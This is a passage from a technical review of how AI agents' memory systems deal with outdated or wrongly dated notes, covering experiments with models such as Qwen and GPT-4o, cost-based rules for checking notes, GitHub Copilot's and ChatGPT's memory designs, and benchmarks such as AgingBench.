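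They then measured the effect of the outdated statement separately. In one condition, the prompt for each of the 74 questions contained the current statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones:

| Model | Current statement and three unrelated | Current, outdated and two unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

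All 50 new errors repeated the outdated value, even though the prompt explained the numbering. The two prompts were almost the same length, so length can't explain the difference.

The model's world knowledge might explain part of the harm from outdated notes. The task makes facts change by adding false statements, such as that the capital of Australia is now Oderzo or that the head of Microsoft is Steve Jobs, so the "outdated" value is often what the model learned in training. Without the list of statements, Qwen2.5-7B got none of the 74 questions right. An earlier version of the prompt encouraged the model to answer "unknown" if unsure, and it did so for 46 of the 74 questions even when it received only the current statement. It evidently rejected some statements because they were false, even with no older statement present. A user's new address doesn't contradict anything the model learned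 in training, so outdated notes may do less harm in an agent's memory than in this test. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with unfamiliar names.

Murshed avoided false statements by using real changes, such as cyclists joining new teams. Two of the study's search methods returned the same current statement first for all 468 questions, but one had deleted the older versions and the other left them further down the list. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly without the older versions and 32.7% with them. The larger model GLM-4.6 answered 97.9% correctly without them and 68.4% with them.

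In that comparison the statements had no dates, so their order was the only clue to which was newer. Qwen2.5-14B seems to have taken the first statements as the oldest. Putting the newest of the similar statements first made its answers 22.9 points less accurate than ranking the statements by similarity. When Murshed reversed the order in the prompt, with the newest last, the same method became 13.9 points more accurate than similarity ranking.

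Including the year in each statement solved most of the problem. Qwen2.5-14B then scored 98.3% with or without the older versions, and GLM-4.6 scored 95.7% with them and 97.2% without. Even a fairly weak model can therefore choose between two versions of a fact if both are correctly dated.

### Notes with the wrong date

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, looked at what happens when the dates are wrong. They tested four sizes of the model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 300 short scenarios such as booking a meeting room. Each scenario had three possible actions. The scenarios formed two suites of 150:

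- In the Benefit suite, the model could only choose correctly by using a stored note. When the note was outdated, the models followed it in 92% to 100% of cases. This is hardly surprising, since they had nothing else to go on.
- In the Safety suite, the prompt also contained the correct current value from an authoritative source, such as the office calendar. The models chose correctly at least 98% of the time without a note, so any errors with an outdated note came from trusting it over the calendar.

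The smallest model followed a plainly old note over the calendar in 19% of cases, and the three larger ones practically never did. Hu and Ramachandran then varied four features of the outdated note in all 16 combinations. They removed the label that identified it as a stored note, gave it a newer date than the current information, attributed it to an official-sounding source, or placed it first. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of cases in which the model followed the outdated note, averaged over the other three features:

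| Parameters | No label | Newer date | Official source | Placed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +23 | +26 | +13 | +22 |
| 1.7 billion | +39 | +15 | +11 | −1 |
| 4 billion | +30 | +52 | +12 | −14 |
| 8 billion | +32 | +56 | +14 | −11 |

Giving the outdated note a newer date misled the two larger models most. In the hardest version of the test, the 8-billion-parameter model followed the outdated note every time. The models followed the outdated note far more often once its date was just one day later than that of the current information, and moving the date further forward made little difference. The effect was also large in two versions of Llama with 3 and 8 billion parameters, at 53 and 41 points.

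The larger models read dates more accurately, which probably explains why a false date misled them more. Preferring the newer of two notes is usually right, so most of the error comes from the false date. But a model that switches to the newer note once the dates are a day apart also ignores how often the fact changes. A new statement about someone's employer that contradicts one from the day before is probably a mistake, but a model that always follows the newest date will accept it. Following the newest date makes more sense for a meeting room, which can change daily.

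Agents can easily give old information a wrong, newer date, for example by copying an old figure into a new summary, rereading an old page, or resetting a note's date at each retrieval. An error of a single day can make such a note override a correct one. The agent should therefore show the reader model the date of the evidence and omit the date it wrote or last used the note.

In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, a written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse. Keeping the label on the stored note removed the jump at one day. In a separate comparison, stating the source and time of both items raised accuracy from 41% to 95% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 79% for the smallest model.

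They tested the models' reasoning mode only on the Benefit suite, where the outdated note was the only evidence, so it is still unclear whether reasoning helps a model notice a suspicious date.

### Larger and newer models

Some tests have used stronger models, but none varied the dates. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested 39 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt assigned values to 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism", and then repeatedly replaced them in mixed order. The model then had to give either the first or the latest value for each category.

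With three values per category, the models found the latest one in 94% of cases on average. With 300 values, accuracy fell to 3%, compared with 25% for the first value. More than half of the errors on the latest value named an earlier one from the same category. Old information had too much influence here, which seems to contradict the discounting that Zhang and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. Predicting the next number in a sequence doesn't require a model to find one entry among thousands.

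The test summarises each model's accuracy over all list lengths in a score with a maximum of about 188:

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

All 39 models scored lower on the latest value than on the first, though the difference was very small for Claude 4.5 Opus. Model size did not predict how well a model found the latest value, and the reasoning models did worst. Some of the scores look doubtful because five models have exactly 162.5 for the first value. The longest lists are also far more demanding than an ordinary prompt, because few facts in an agent's memory have 300 versions.

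Wang and Sun, who introduced the latest-value test in *Unable to Forget* (2025), tried adding instructions to disregard earlier values. Telling models to forget the old values of particular categories increased the interference from those values.

Stronger models also do better on FactConsolidation. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete lists, which are about 6,000 to 262,000 tokens long. It answered 90% of the single-hop questions and 60% of the multi-hop questions correctly. They also cite published GPT-5-mini scores of 78% on single-hop and 28% on multi-hop questions for the longest list alone. In the benchmark's original comparison, GPT-4o had the best long-context result, 60% on single-hop questions.

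Part of the remaining gap comes from the benchmark. Pakhomov and Nijkamp wrote a program that applies the task's rule and always takes the newest statement. For 67 of the 800 questions, the official answer depends on a statement that a later one replaced. In one case, a later statement changes India's capital from New Delhi to Grosseto, but the official answer is still New Delhi. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the official answer to 10.4% of these questions, compared with 84.7% of the questions that the program solved. Almost all of the 67 are multi-hop questions, so multi-hop scores are low partly because models were marked wrong for following the rule.

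### Finding the candidates before choosing one

A model that answers directly must simultaneously find the statements about the right fact, ignore the others, apply the rule about which is newer, and disregard what it learned in training. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) splits this into two steps. The model first lists every retrieved statement that answers the question, with its number, without choosing between them. A line of code then selects the statement with the highest number.

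On single-hop questions about the longest list, this method scored 82% with GPT-4o-mini and 93% with GPT-4o. In the benchmark's published comparison, the best memory system scored 54%, and Mem0 and Zep scored 18% and 7%. These are general systems without a built-in newest-version rule, so the comparison is weak evidence of their quality in other tasks.

Reddy and Challaram's control experiment shows where the improvement came from. GPT-4o-mini received the same ten retrieved statements in three versions of the method:

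| Method | Average over four list lengths | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists candidates, then a second call picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists candidates, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Replacing the model with code in the second step added only two points on average and nothing on the longest list. The model could evidently compare two numbers once it had a clean list of candidates. Most of the gain came from making that list first, although the direct version also used a different prompt and a setting that makes answers more random. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Code still always gives the same result for the same candidates, and developers can test it separately.

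The statements in FactConsolidation are unusually easy to process this way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's program solved 94% of the single-hop questions using only 35 sentence patterns and some rules for linking facts, without a language model. Notes from real conversations don't follow fixed patterns and seldom have reliable serial numbers.

The two-step method brought no improvement on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. Reddy and Challaram used 45 questions about facts that had changed, with the time of each chat in place of a serial number. The two-step method answered 26 correctly and the direct method 29, a difference that could easily be chance. The direct method solved five questions that the two-step method missed. Three of them required a "yes" or "no", one asked for the state before the current one, and one required combining information from an earlier period. Taking the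 newest value was wrong for the last two. An agent that uses the two-step method therefore has to determine first whether a question is about the present, and choose the rule accordingly.

The first step can also fail. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, tried a similar method on FactConsolidation with GPT-4o-mini. An early prompt often grouped statements about different facts together, so keeping only the newest statement in each group deleted statements that nothing had replaced. A better prompt fixed this on the questions used to develop it. But on 100 new questions about a longer list, the model found the necessary evidence for only 26, and the gain shrank to three points, which could be due to chance.

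### Removing old notes before the model reads them

An agent can also resolve conflicts itself and give the reader model only the notes it considers current. In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, the smallest Qwen3 model was 95% accurate when the outdated item was removed, and the other three were 100% accurate. The two smallest models needed this step to become reliable, since they had reached only 79% and 72% with sources and times in the prompt.

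The agent may remove the wrong note, and the reader model then cannot give the right answer, as it still might with both notes in the prompt. Suppose the model always answers correctly from the current note alone and chooses wrongly with probability s when it sees both. Removing one note is then worthwhile only if the agent removes the wrong one with a probability below s. In Poikarayil and colleagues' experiment, s was 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 12% for Qwen3-14B. The agent therefore has to judge much more accurately to help the stronger model, and for a model that rarely confuses dated notes, removal may cause more errors than it prevents.

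Vinayaka measured this trade-off on 530 synthetic questions, each with about ten notes. When every note was correctly labeled, removing the outdated ones raised accuracy from 60.0% to 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini, from 55.8% to 76.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 58.3% to 81.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Adding headings and bullet points without removing anything made no clear difference.

Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. For GPT-4o-mini, which answered 62.3% of this smaller set of 204 questions correctly without any labels, accuracy changed by these percentage points:

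| Correct labels | Removing notes labelled outdated | Keeping all notes and showing the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| 89% | +10.8 | +9.3 |
| 83% | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| 74% | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| 61% | −9.8 | −11.8 |
| 55% | −12.3 | −11.8 |

Keeping all the notes with their labels was no safer than removing some. The correct note was always in the prompt, but a wrong label led the model away from it, much as a wrong date does. In this test, leaving all the notes unlabelled was the better choice for an agent that can't judge which ones are current.

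Removing a current note by mistake does more harm than leaving an outdated one in the prompt. With 20% of the relevant labels wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 still gained 18.0 points when the mistakes left outdated notes in, but only 4.7 when they removed current ones. With 40% wrong, it gained 10.7 points in the first case and lost 3.3 in the second. An agent should therefore remove a note only if it is fairly sure that another has replaced it.

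Claude Sonnet 5 is the newest reader model in any of these experiments, and it benefited most from correct removal. However, Vinayaka switched off the model's reasoning and limited its answers to 60 tokens, so the result probably understates how well it can handle conflicting notes. In Shao and colleagues' test of overlapping reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made nearly exact calculations, which suggests that strong models can weigh evidence well when the prompt describes it fully. But that test contained no outdated notes, and most of the evidence that outdated notes mislead a reader model comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

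Developers can choose between the two approaches by testing both on their own agent, using questions with known answers. Vinayaka did this with GPT-4o-mini. For each level of label errors, 102 questions were used to choose between removing notes and leaving them all in. On 102 other questions, this choice gave an average accuracy of 65.5%, compared with 64.1% for always removing notes and 56.9% for never removing them.

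## When to check, refresh or delete a note

An agent that doubts a note can often look the fact up again by opening a file, running a build or asking the user, instead of simply trusting or deleting the note. But checks take time and can annoy people, and an agent that checked every note before every use would gain little from having a memory.

### When a check is worth its cost

An agent should check a note before acting on it if

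$$p \times L > c$$

where p is the probability that the note is stale, L is the loss from acting on it if it is, and c is the cost of the check. The probability comes from the change rate and the age of the last evidence, while the loss depends on what the agent is about to do.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to send either printed documents or a valuable item to an address that the user supplied sixty days ago. The note is the same in both cases, so the agent can't use a score based only on the note to decide when to check the address.

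Suppose people move once every ten years on average, so the address is stale with a probability of 0.016. Losing the documents would cost 5 dollars and losing the item 2,000. The agent can look at the user's customer account for 1 cent, or ask the user, which takes about a dollar's worth of their time:

| Shipment | Expected loss without a check | Look at the account (0.01 dollars) | Ask the user (1 dollar) |
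|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.08 dollars | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Valuable item | 33 dollars | Worth it | Worth it |

The rule assumes that the check is always right and supplies the correct value. If the check shows only that the address is wrong, and the agent has to cancel the shipment, L is the loss from a wrong delivery minus the cost of cancelling. If the address is so doubtful that the agent would cancel without checking, the benefit of the check is that good shipments can go ahead, so it is worthwhile if (1 − p) times the cost of cancelling exceeds c.

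A check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. Wang and colleagues show that scoring a check by how much it lowers the expected loss of the planned action never gives a positive score. When the action is fixed, results that raise its expected loss offset those that lower it, so the average stays the same and an agent using this score would never check anything.

Real checks can also be wrong. A customer account that the user forgot to update will confirm the old address. Suppose an address has a one-in-ten chance of being stale, cancelling costs 20 dollars, and a one-dollar check gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the check contradicts the note, the probability that the address is stale rises only to 0.5. If it confirms the note, the probability falls to 0.012. Wang and colleagues' formulas then give the best action for each size of loss:

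| Loss from a wrong delivery | Best action |
|---|---|
| Less than 51 dollars | Ship without checking |
| 51 to 1,540 dollars | Check first |
| More than 1,540 dollars | Cancel without checking |

If 5,000 dollars is at stake, the expected loss is still 61 dollars after a check confirms the address, which is more than the cost of cancelling. The agent therefore needs a more reliable check, such as asking the user directly.

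A check also makes the note safer for later uses, which the simple rule ignores. If an agent uses a note regularly, it can check it on a schedule. Suppose it uses the note u times a day, the fact changes at a rate of λ per day, and the agent doesn't notice a change until its next check. With T days between checks, the note is stale on any given day with a probability of about λT/2, as long as T is much shorter than the fact's usual lifetime. The daily loss is therefore λuLT/2 and the daily cost of checking is c/T. Their sum is smallest when

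$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda u L}}$$

An agent that sends documents to the address every day should ask the user roughly every 38 days, or look at the account roughly every four days. If people moved four times as often, it should check twice as often.

### Which notes agents choose to check

Wang and colleagues built a program called AMV-Guard to calculate whether a check is worthwhile. Before an action with outside consequences, it lists the facts the action relies on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs only the checks that could usefully change the decision. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use tools such as messaging and phone settings.

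Without checks, 66.7% of test cases ended in a harmful action. Checking everything reduced this only to 23.7%, probably because some checks gave wrong results and some facts had no check. AMV-Guard reduced it to zero and let every safe action through, with 38% lower checking costs than checking everything. However, it was calibrated on other tasks from the same environment. In a second environment, AppWorld, a simplified version cut harmful actions from 19.0% to 7.9%, but task completion also fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

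Language models choose poorly which notes to check when they can check only a few. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, an agent inherits six notes and can look up the sources of only two before making a business decision. One note reports that a discount failed and forbids using it again, but a newer record has withdrawn the ban. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up this note in only 20% of cases, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated ban. When the experimenter replaced one of their two lookups with this one, so that the models saw the newer record, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

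The models looked up the note far more often, in 67% of cases, when it contained no ban. They seem to check a note less often when it sounds settled. Showing the date of the latest source record next to each note made no clear difference, but a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that limit a possible action raised correct decisions by 89 points in a further test. The instruction suited that test well, since the outdated ban concerned the most tempting option. It also fits the checking rule, because a note that forbids an option is more likely to change the decision than one that supports the existing plan.

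### Comparing notes with what the agent already sees

A check costs almost nothing if the agent already has current information in front of it. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), language models cross a frozen lake of 8 × 8 squares without falling into a hole. The agent's memory has a note on every square, but some of the ice has since melted and some holes have frozen over. The prompt also contains the current map. With 12 to 16 changes clustered in one part of the lake, GPT-4o got these results:

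| What the agent did with its notes | Fell into a hole | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Used all of them | 74.4% | 14.4% |
| Checked them itself once | 66.0% | 16.0% |
| Used them after a separate step had removed those that contradicted the map | 31.6% | 32.8% |
| Had no notes | 28.0% | 28.8% |

Filtering removed most of the harm the outdated notes caused, but the agent was about as safe with no notes at all, because the current map already showed everything the notes could have contributed. An agent that saw only its immediate surroundings would have more use for its notes but could check fewer of them.

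The filter reduced deaths less for stronger navigators. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell into a hole in 49.6% of attempts with all its notes, 31.2% with the filter, and 30.0% with no notes. When the map was a picture, filtering did not consistently help. GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% of the notes that wrongly called a hole safe and 5.0% of those that correctly called a square safe, so its check gave almost no information about which notes were dangerous.

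### GitHub Copilot checks notes against the code

Programming agents can check many of their notes easily because they have access to the code. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* describes how GitHub's programming agents store each fact with citations to the lines of code that support it. For example, one note records that a version number must match in three places and lists the file and line of each.

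When a session starts, Copilot puts the most recent notes about the repository into the prompt. Before applying a note, the agent opens the cited lines. If the code contradicts the note or the lines no longer exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the lines still support the note and the note is useful, the agent stores it again, which refreshes its date. VS Code's documentation describes a newer version in which the agent can upvote a note it has verified instead of storing it again, and downvote an outdated one.

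GitHub considered a background service to resolve conflicts and remove outdated notes, but expected it to be complex and expensive. Agents would also still have had to check notes when using them, because a note can be right on one branch (a parallel version of the code) and wrong on another. Checking a note takes a few file reads and added no significant delay in GitHub's tests, so it is worth doing even when the chance of a serious error is small.

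To test the system, GitHub planted false notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents found the contradictions and corrected the notes in all test cases, but doesn't say how many there were. False notes with bad citations are also relatively easy to catch. By contrast, if a developer adds the version number in a fourth place, the three cited lines still look right and the agent will consider the incomplete note correct.

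GitHub also ran an A/B test in which only some users got the memory feature. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) when it had memory and 83% when it did not. Positive feedback on automated code reviews rose from 75% to 77% with memory. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test measured memory as a whole, so it didn't isolate the effect of checking citations or deleting old notes. To measure the effect of deletion, GitHub would have to compare versions that delete notes at different rates.

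### What a 28-day limit assumes

When GitHub opened the memory to all paying users in January 2026, it announced that notes expired automatically after 28 days. According to GitHub's later documentation, this applies only to unused notes, and the timer may reset whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses a note. The practical change may be smaller than it sounds, because agents could already refresh a note's date by storing it again.

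Any fixed limit suits some facts better than others. If facts change at a constant rate, these are the results of deleting every note after 28 days:

| Average lifetime of the fact | Stale after 28 days | True notes deleted for each stale one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 61% | 0.6 |
| 90 days | 27% | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 7% | 12.5 |
| 5 years | 1.5% | 65 |

A 28-day limit keeps the chance that a note is stale below 10% only if facts last nine months or longer on average. For facts that last a month on average, the limit is too long. If an agent writes notes about such facts at a steady pace, about 35% of those in memory will be stale at any time. For facts that last a year or more, the limit deletes mostly correct notes.

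Resetting a note's expiry timer after a successful check, not at every retrieval, protects long-lasting facts that the agent uses often. Notes that the agent needs only once a year, such as the steps for renewing a licence, will still disappear. How much this matters depends on how easily the agent can recover the information. It can usually work out a coding convention again from the code, but a user has to repeat a forgotten preference.

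Preferences are also harder to check. Copilot may support them with quotes from the user, but a quote only shows what the user wanted when they wrote it. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses its "best judgment" to confirm that a preference still applies. If that judgment resets the timer, an outdated preference can stay in memory for as long as the agent keeps using it.

### ChatGPT rewrites its notes in the background

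ChatGPT can't open a file to find out whether a user is still in Singapore, so OpenAI uses a background process called dreaming, which goes through the user's conversations and rewrites the memory. The first version, from April 2025, supplemented a list of saved notes, and the June 2026 version replaced both. In OpenAI's travel example, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and ChatGPT goes back to recommending restaurants near the user's home.

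The rewrite keeps the trip as a fact about the past, and it works because the original note contains a date. But it assumes that the trip took place. If the user cancelled without telling ChatGPT, the rewritten note would be false, while "You planned to visit Singapore in July 2026" would be correct either way. ChatGPT also can't use the passage of time to detect changes without a known date, such as a move to another city. It needs a clue in a later conversation, or the user has to correct the summary that ChatGPT now shows them.

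The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that OpenAI's score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% over the same year that its score for staying current rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. OpenAI disclosed what kind of prompts it used and that it compared three generations of the memory system, but not how many prompts it used, where they came from, how it graded the answers, or whether the same language model answered in each year. Part of the improvement could therefore come from a better language model.

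OpenAI also didn't report how often the process changed notes that were still correct. A system that treated every old plan as finished could do well on a test made up of outdated notes while damaging many correct ones. Background rewriting also takes a lot of computing power, since it processes notes that nobody may ever use again. Before OpenAI could offer the system to free users, it had to cut the computing power needed for them to about a fifth of the earlier amount.

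### Deleting, archiving or marking as superseded

Once an agent has established that a note is stale, it has to decide what to do with the old value:

| Treatment of the old note | Questions about the past | If the agent made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or overwrite it | The agent can't answer them | The value is lost |
| Move it to an archive outside the normal search | The agent can answer if it searches the archive | The agent can restore the note |
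| Mark it as superseded and add an end date | The agent can find the value for a given date | The agent can restore the note |

An archived note may still be true. The system in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) archives superseded facts, but also new information from sources with a poor reputation, which it can restore if that information later proves useful. A note marked as superseded, however, has a known replacement, and the system links the two in both directions so the agent can trace a fact back through all its earlier values.

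How much it matters to keep old values depends on what people ask. *Mem++* (2026) reports that questions in organisations concern past versions as often as the current one. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) compared several memory systems on synthetic histories of software projects, with 93 questions about earlier values. Mem0, which overwrote old values in this test, answered 27 correctly. The paper's own system, also called LEDGER, keeps old values and gives each an end date. It answered 69 correctly, and a model that received the entire history answered 74.

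The systems also differed in how they extracted and retrieved facts, and Islam and colleagues designed LEDGER and the test together, so the gap isn't entirely due to overwriting. But 27 of Mem0's answers gave a later value for an earlier date, which is the error expected when a memory has lost the original value. Across all 512 questions, the model with the entire history in its prompt gave 65 answers containing a value it should not have given, such as one from an outdated document, compared with four for LEDGER.

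An old value can also mislead the reader model if the search returns it as a separate note. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) found that a system that mentioned the previous value within the new note answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly, while one that stored dated versions separately answered 72. An agent could write "Has lived in Portland since June 2026, previously in Seattle" to make clear which city is current. A fact with dozens of earlier values would need a separate history.

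Keeping the old note doesn't help if nobody notices that it was replaced by mistake. In Spencer's tests, one system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and a note about a passing cold then replaced it. The allergy was still in the store, but a search limited to current facts would no longer find it. The agent should therefore check before it retires a note whose loss could do serious harm, just as it would before acting on such a note. For an allergy, asking the user one question is a small burden compared with the harm that losing the note could cause.

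An agent can still use a note marked as superseded to answer questions about the past, so marking it is not enough when a user asks the agent to forget something. LEDGER erases all versions of the fact and keeps only a marker that a deletion took place. A variant that also stores the original conversation removes the messages that mention the value. In tests where the request only described the fact, LEDGER never passed a value it had been asked to forget to the reader model. Mem0 passed on such values for 18 questions and repeated them to the user for 17, but Islam and colleagues had not connected Mem0's delete function to such requests.

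According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026), when a user asks Copilot to forget something, it downvotes the note where voting is available and directs the user to the settings page to delete it, rather than deleting the note itself. To delete a fact completely, the agent also has to remove it from derived notes, since a summary may repeat the fact after the original note is gone. A "derived from" field lets the agent find the summaries it has to rewrite without the deleted fact.

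## Testing whether an agent forgets at the right rate

A simulation lets a developer measure an agent's error exactly, because a program generates both the true state and the noisy observations. In ordinary use, nobody knows the true state well enough to tell whether the agent drops its old notes too early or too late.

### Three runs with a known truth

Suppose the agent logs 100 builds and then estimates the typical build time. As before, a single build differs from the typical time by about a minute (R = 1). In a constant run, the typical time stays at 12 minutes. In a drifting run, it follows a random walk with Q = 0.1. In a jump run, it stays at 12 minutes for 100 builds, then jumps to 22 minutes and stays there.

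Three rules should then get very different scores. The reset rule here averages all builds since its last reset, and it resets whenever a build's surprise score is above 3.

| Rule | Constant run: error variance | Drifting run: error variance | Jump run: builds until the average error is at most a minute | Constant run: loss of valid history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all builds | 0.01 | 3.29 | 900 | None |
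| Fixed gain of 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 8 | Gradual, in every run |
| Reset rule | 0.01 without a false alarm | Varies between about 0.3 and 1 | 1 | Sudden, in about one run in four |

With a plain average, the error is tiny in the constant run and keeps growing in the drifting run. With a fixed gain, the error in the constant run stops falling, no matter how many builds the agent logs. With the reset rule, the error is usually small but jumps to about three minutes after a false alarm.

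A developer can also work out the agent's gain from each run. If the error variance in the constant run levels off at V, the gain is 2V/(V + R). In the jump run, the gain is the share of the remaining gap that the agent closes with each build. The agent discounts at a fixed rate if the two figures agree, and reacts to surprise if the second is much higher.

A test with only large jumps would make resetting look better than it is, because the reset rule is slow to detect small ones. After a two-minute jump, a fixed gain of 0.27 brings the average error below a minute in three builds. The reset rule has only a 16% chance of detecting such a jump at each build, so it typically takes about five builds.

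A single run is too noisy to tell these rules apart, but 50 repeats are enough because they make the measured error variance accurate to about 20%. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) plots the squared error at each step around a known change, averaged over 5,000 test sequences. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) groups the error and the gain by the time since each jump or outlier and averages each group. Adding a few outliers to the constant run would show whether an agent mistakes them for jumps.

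A good test also leaves some gaps between observations. In the simulations of *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), each quantity keeps drifting whether or not the agent observes it, so after ten weeks without a build, the agent's gain should rise from 0.27 to 0.56.

The same test works for facts stated in sentences, with a penicillin allergy in place of the constant build time and a change of employer in place of the jump. If the old employer has been mentioned ten times, a system that counts mentions needs eleven mentions of the new one to switch, while a "newest wins" rule needs one. The developer should keep asking about the allergy as other facts change, because a system that forgets everything would pass a test that only checks for outdated answers. *Can an Agent Rethink What It Knows?* (2026) changes one of four facts, and its score requires the agent to get the new value and the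 three unchanged facts right at the same time. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* reports that its system cancelled still-valid notes at a rate of 5.2%, which rose to 19.0% when the system no longer verified each suspected consequence of a change.

### Finding the step that failed

An outdated answer doesn't show where the agent went wrong. A developer can find out by asking four questions in order:

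| Question | Where to look | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent write down the update? | The stored notes | If not, writing failed |
| Did the search return the update? | The list of retrieved notes | If not, retrieval failed |
| Did the outdated note come with it? | The same list | If so, repeat the request without it; a correct answer means the outdated note misled the model |
| Which value did the agent act on? | The answer or tool calls | If neither, the agent ignored its memory |

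Murshed measures how often the top five search results contain both a current and an outdated version of the fact. A system can lower this figure by deleting the current version, so Murshed always reports the figure alongside how often the current version is present.

Murshed's test of Graphiti shows why the order of the questions matters. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks and ranked the current statement first for only 35% of 150 questions. When Murshed made the search use the marks, this rose to 83%, and the reader model's accuracy rose from 59% to 89%. A developer who saw only the wrong answers might have tried to improve conflict detection, which already worked in most cases.

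A test that only checks whether the search results contain the right value can miss failures. Zhu and colleagues asked seven memory systems which bank a user's budget app works with, and six named the bank for Alex's app instead. A plain search over the raw conversation found both banks, but not the line saying that the other app was Alex's. To find where such failures occur, Zhu and colleagues replace one step at a time with a perfect version. They first give the reader model every stored item about the right answer and its competitors, and then the original lines of conversation. The stored items were enough to correct three of the six systems. The other three answered correctly only from the original lines, because they had not recorded the link between the app and its bank in their notes.

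gpt-6-luna got at most 3% of questions wrong after 50 sessions when its prompt contained the original lines. It got 20% wrong when Zhu and colleagues mixed those lines with what Mem0 had retrieved, so irrelevant notes can cause errors even when the evidence is complete. The test also needs the question about the agent's action, because Chao and colleagues found that models often recognise that a memory is outdated but don't use the new fact.

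### AgingBench

The tests by Zhu and colleagues are part of AgingBench, a benchmark that tracks how an agent's memory gets worse over weeks of simulated use. It distinguishes four kinds of degradation:

- **Compression** loses details as the agent writes and rewrites its notes. The score is the share of facts missing from memory at the end.
- **Interference** occurs when similar notes crowd out the right one. The score is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory.
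- **Revision** failures occur when a value changes and the agent answers with another version. The score is the share of changed attributes for which this happens.
- **Maintenance** losses follow an operation on the agent itself. The score is the additional share of stored facts lost after the developers replace the model that maintains the notes.

A program inserts facts into everyday conversations in six settings, such as research, software planning and travel. The main experiments have 50 sessions with about 122,000 tokens in total, and test the agent at ten points. Each result averages 18 separate histories. Some attributes have 24 successive values, and others never change and serve as controls. Fixed rules mark the answers, so no language model acts as judge. These are the losses with gpt-6-luna, in percent or percentage points:

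| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversation | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Consolidating | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| Notebook the model edits itself | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

MemoryOS and the raw search resemble the plain average because they keep everything and adopt new values slowly. Consolidating resembles a gain close to 1. The notebook avoids both faults, but only while a capable model edits it. When gpt-4o-mini took over the editing at session 30, the notebook lost another 18% of its facts, though this varied widely between histories.

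An agent can also lose more stored facts when a newer model takes over its memory. After Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 as the maintainer of the Consolidating memory, 64% more of the stored facts disappeared than without the replacement. Developers should therefore repeat their tests after every model upgrade.

The histories are synthetic, and most questions name the fact being tested. When Zhu and colleagues instead gave the agents tasks that depended on the fact, such as drafting an email to "my current nutritionist", accuracy fell across the systems they tested, though most of the failed replies still looked complete.

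### Comparing with no memory at all

In the build-time test, an agent without memory can use only the newest build, which gives an error variance of 1 in every run. The plain average has an error variance of 3.29 in the drifting run, so the agent would do better with no memory in that run. A benchmark that compares only memory systems would not show this.

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, include this baseline in tests of agents that use tools for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A user mentions a fact in one session, sometimes changes it in another, and later asks for something that depends on it. An automatic check makes sure the agent can't find the value anywhere else. In the main tests with gpt-4.1-mini, the agent completed none of these tasks without memory, and between 55% and 100% of the easiest ones with it.

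When a fact had changed, agents succeeded in 35% to 70% of cases with similarity search, depending on the domain. They succeeded in 70% to 100% with a summary that a language model rewrote after each session, and in 75% to 100% with a fact store that overwrote old values.

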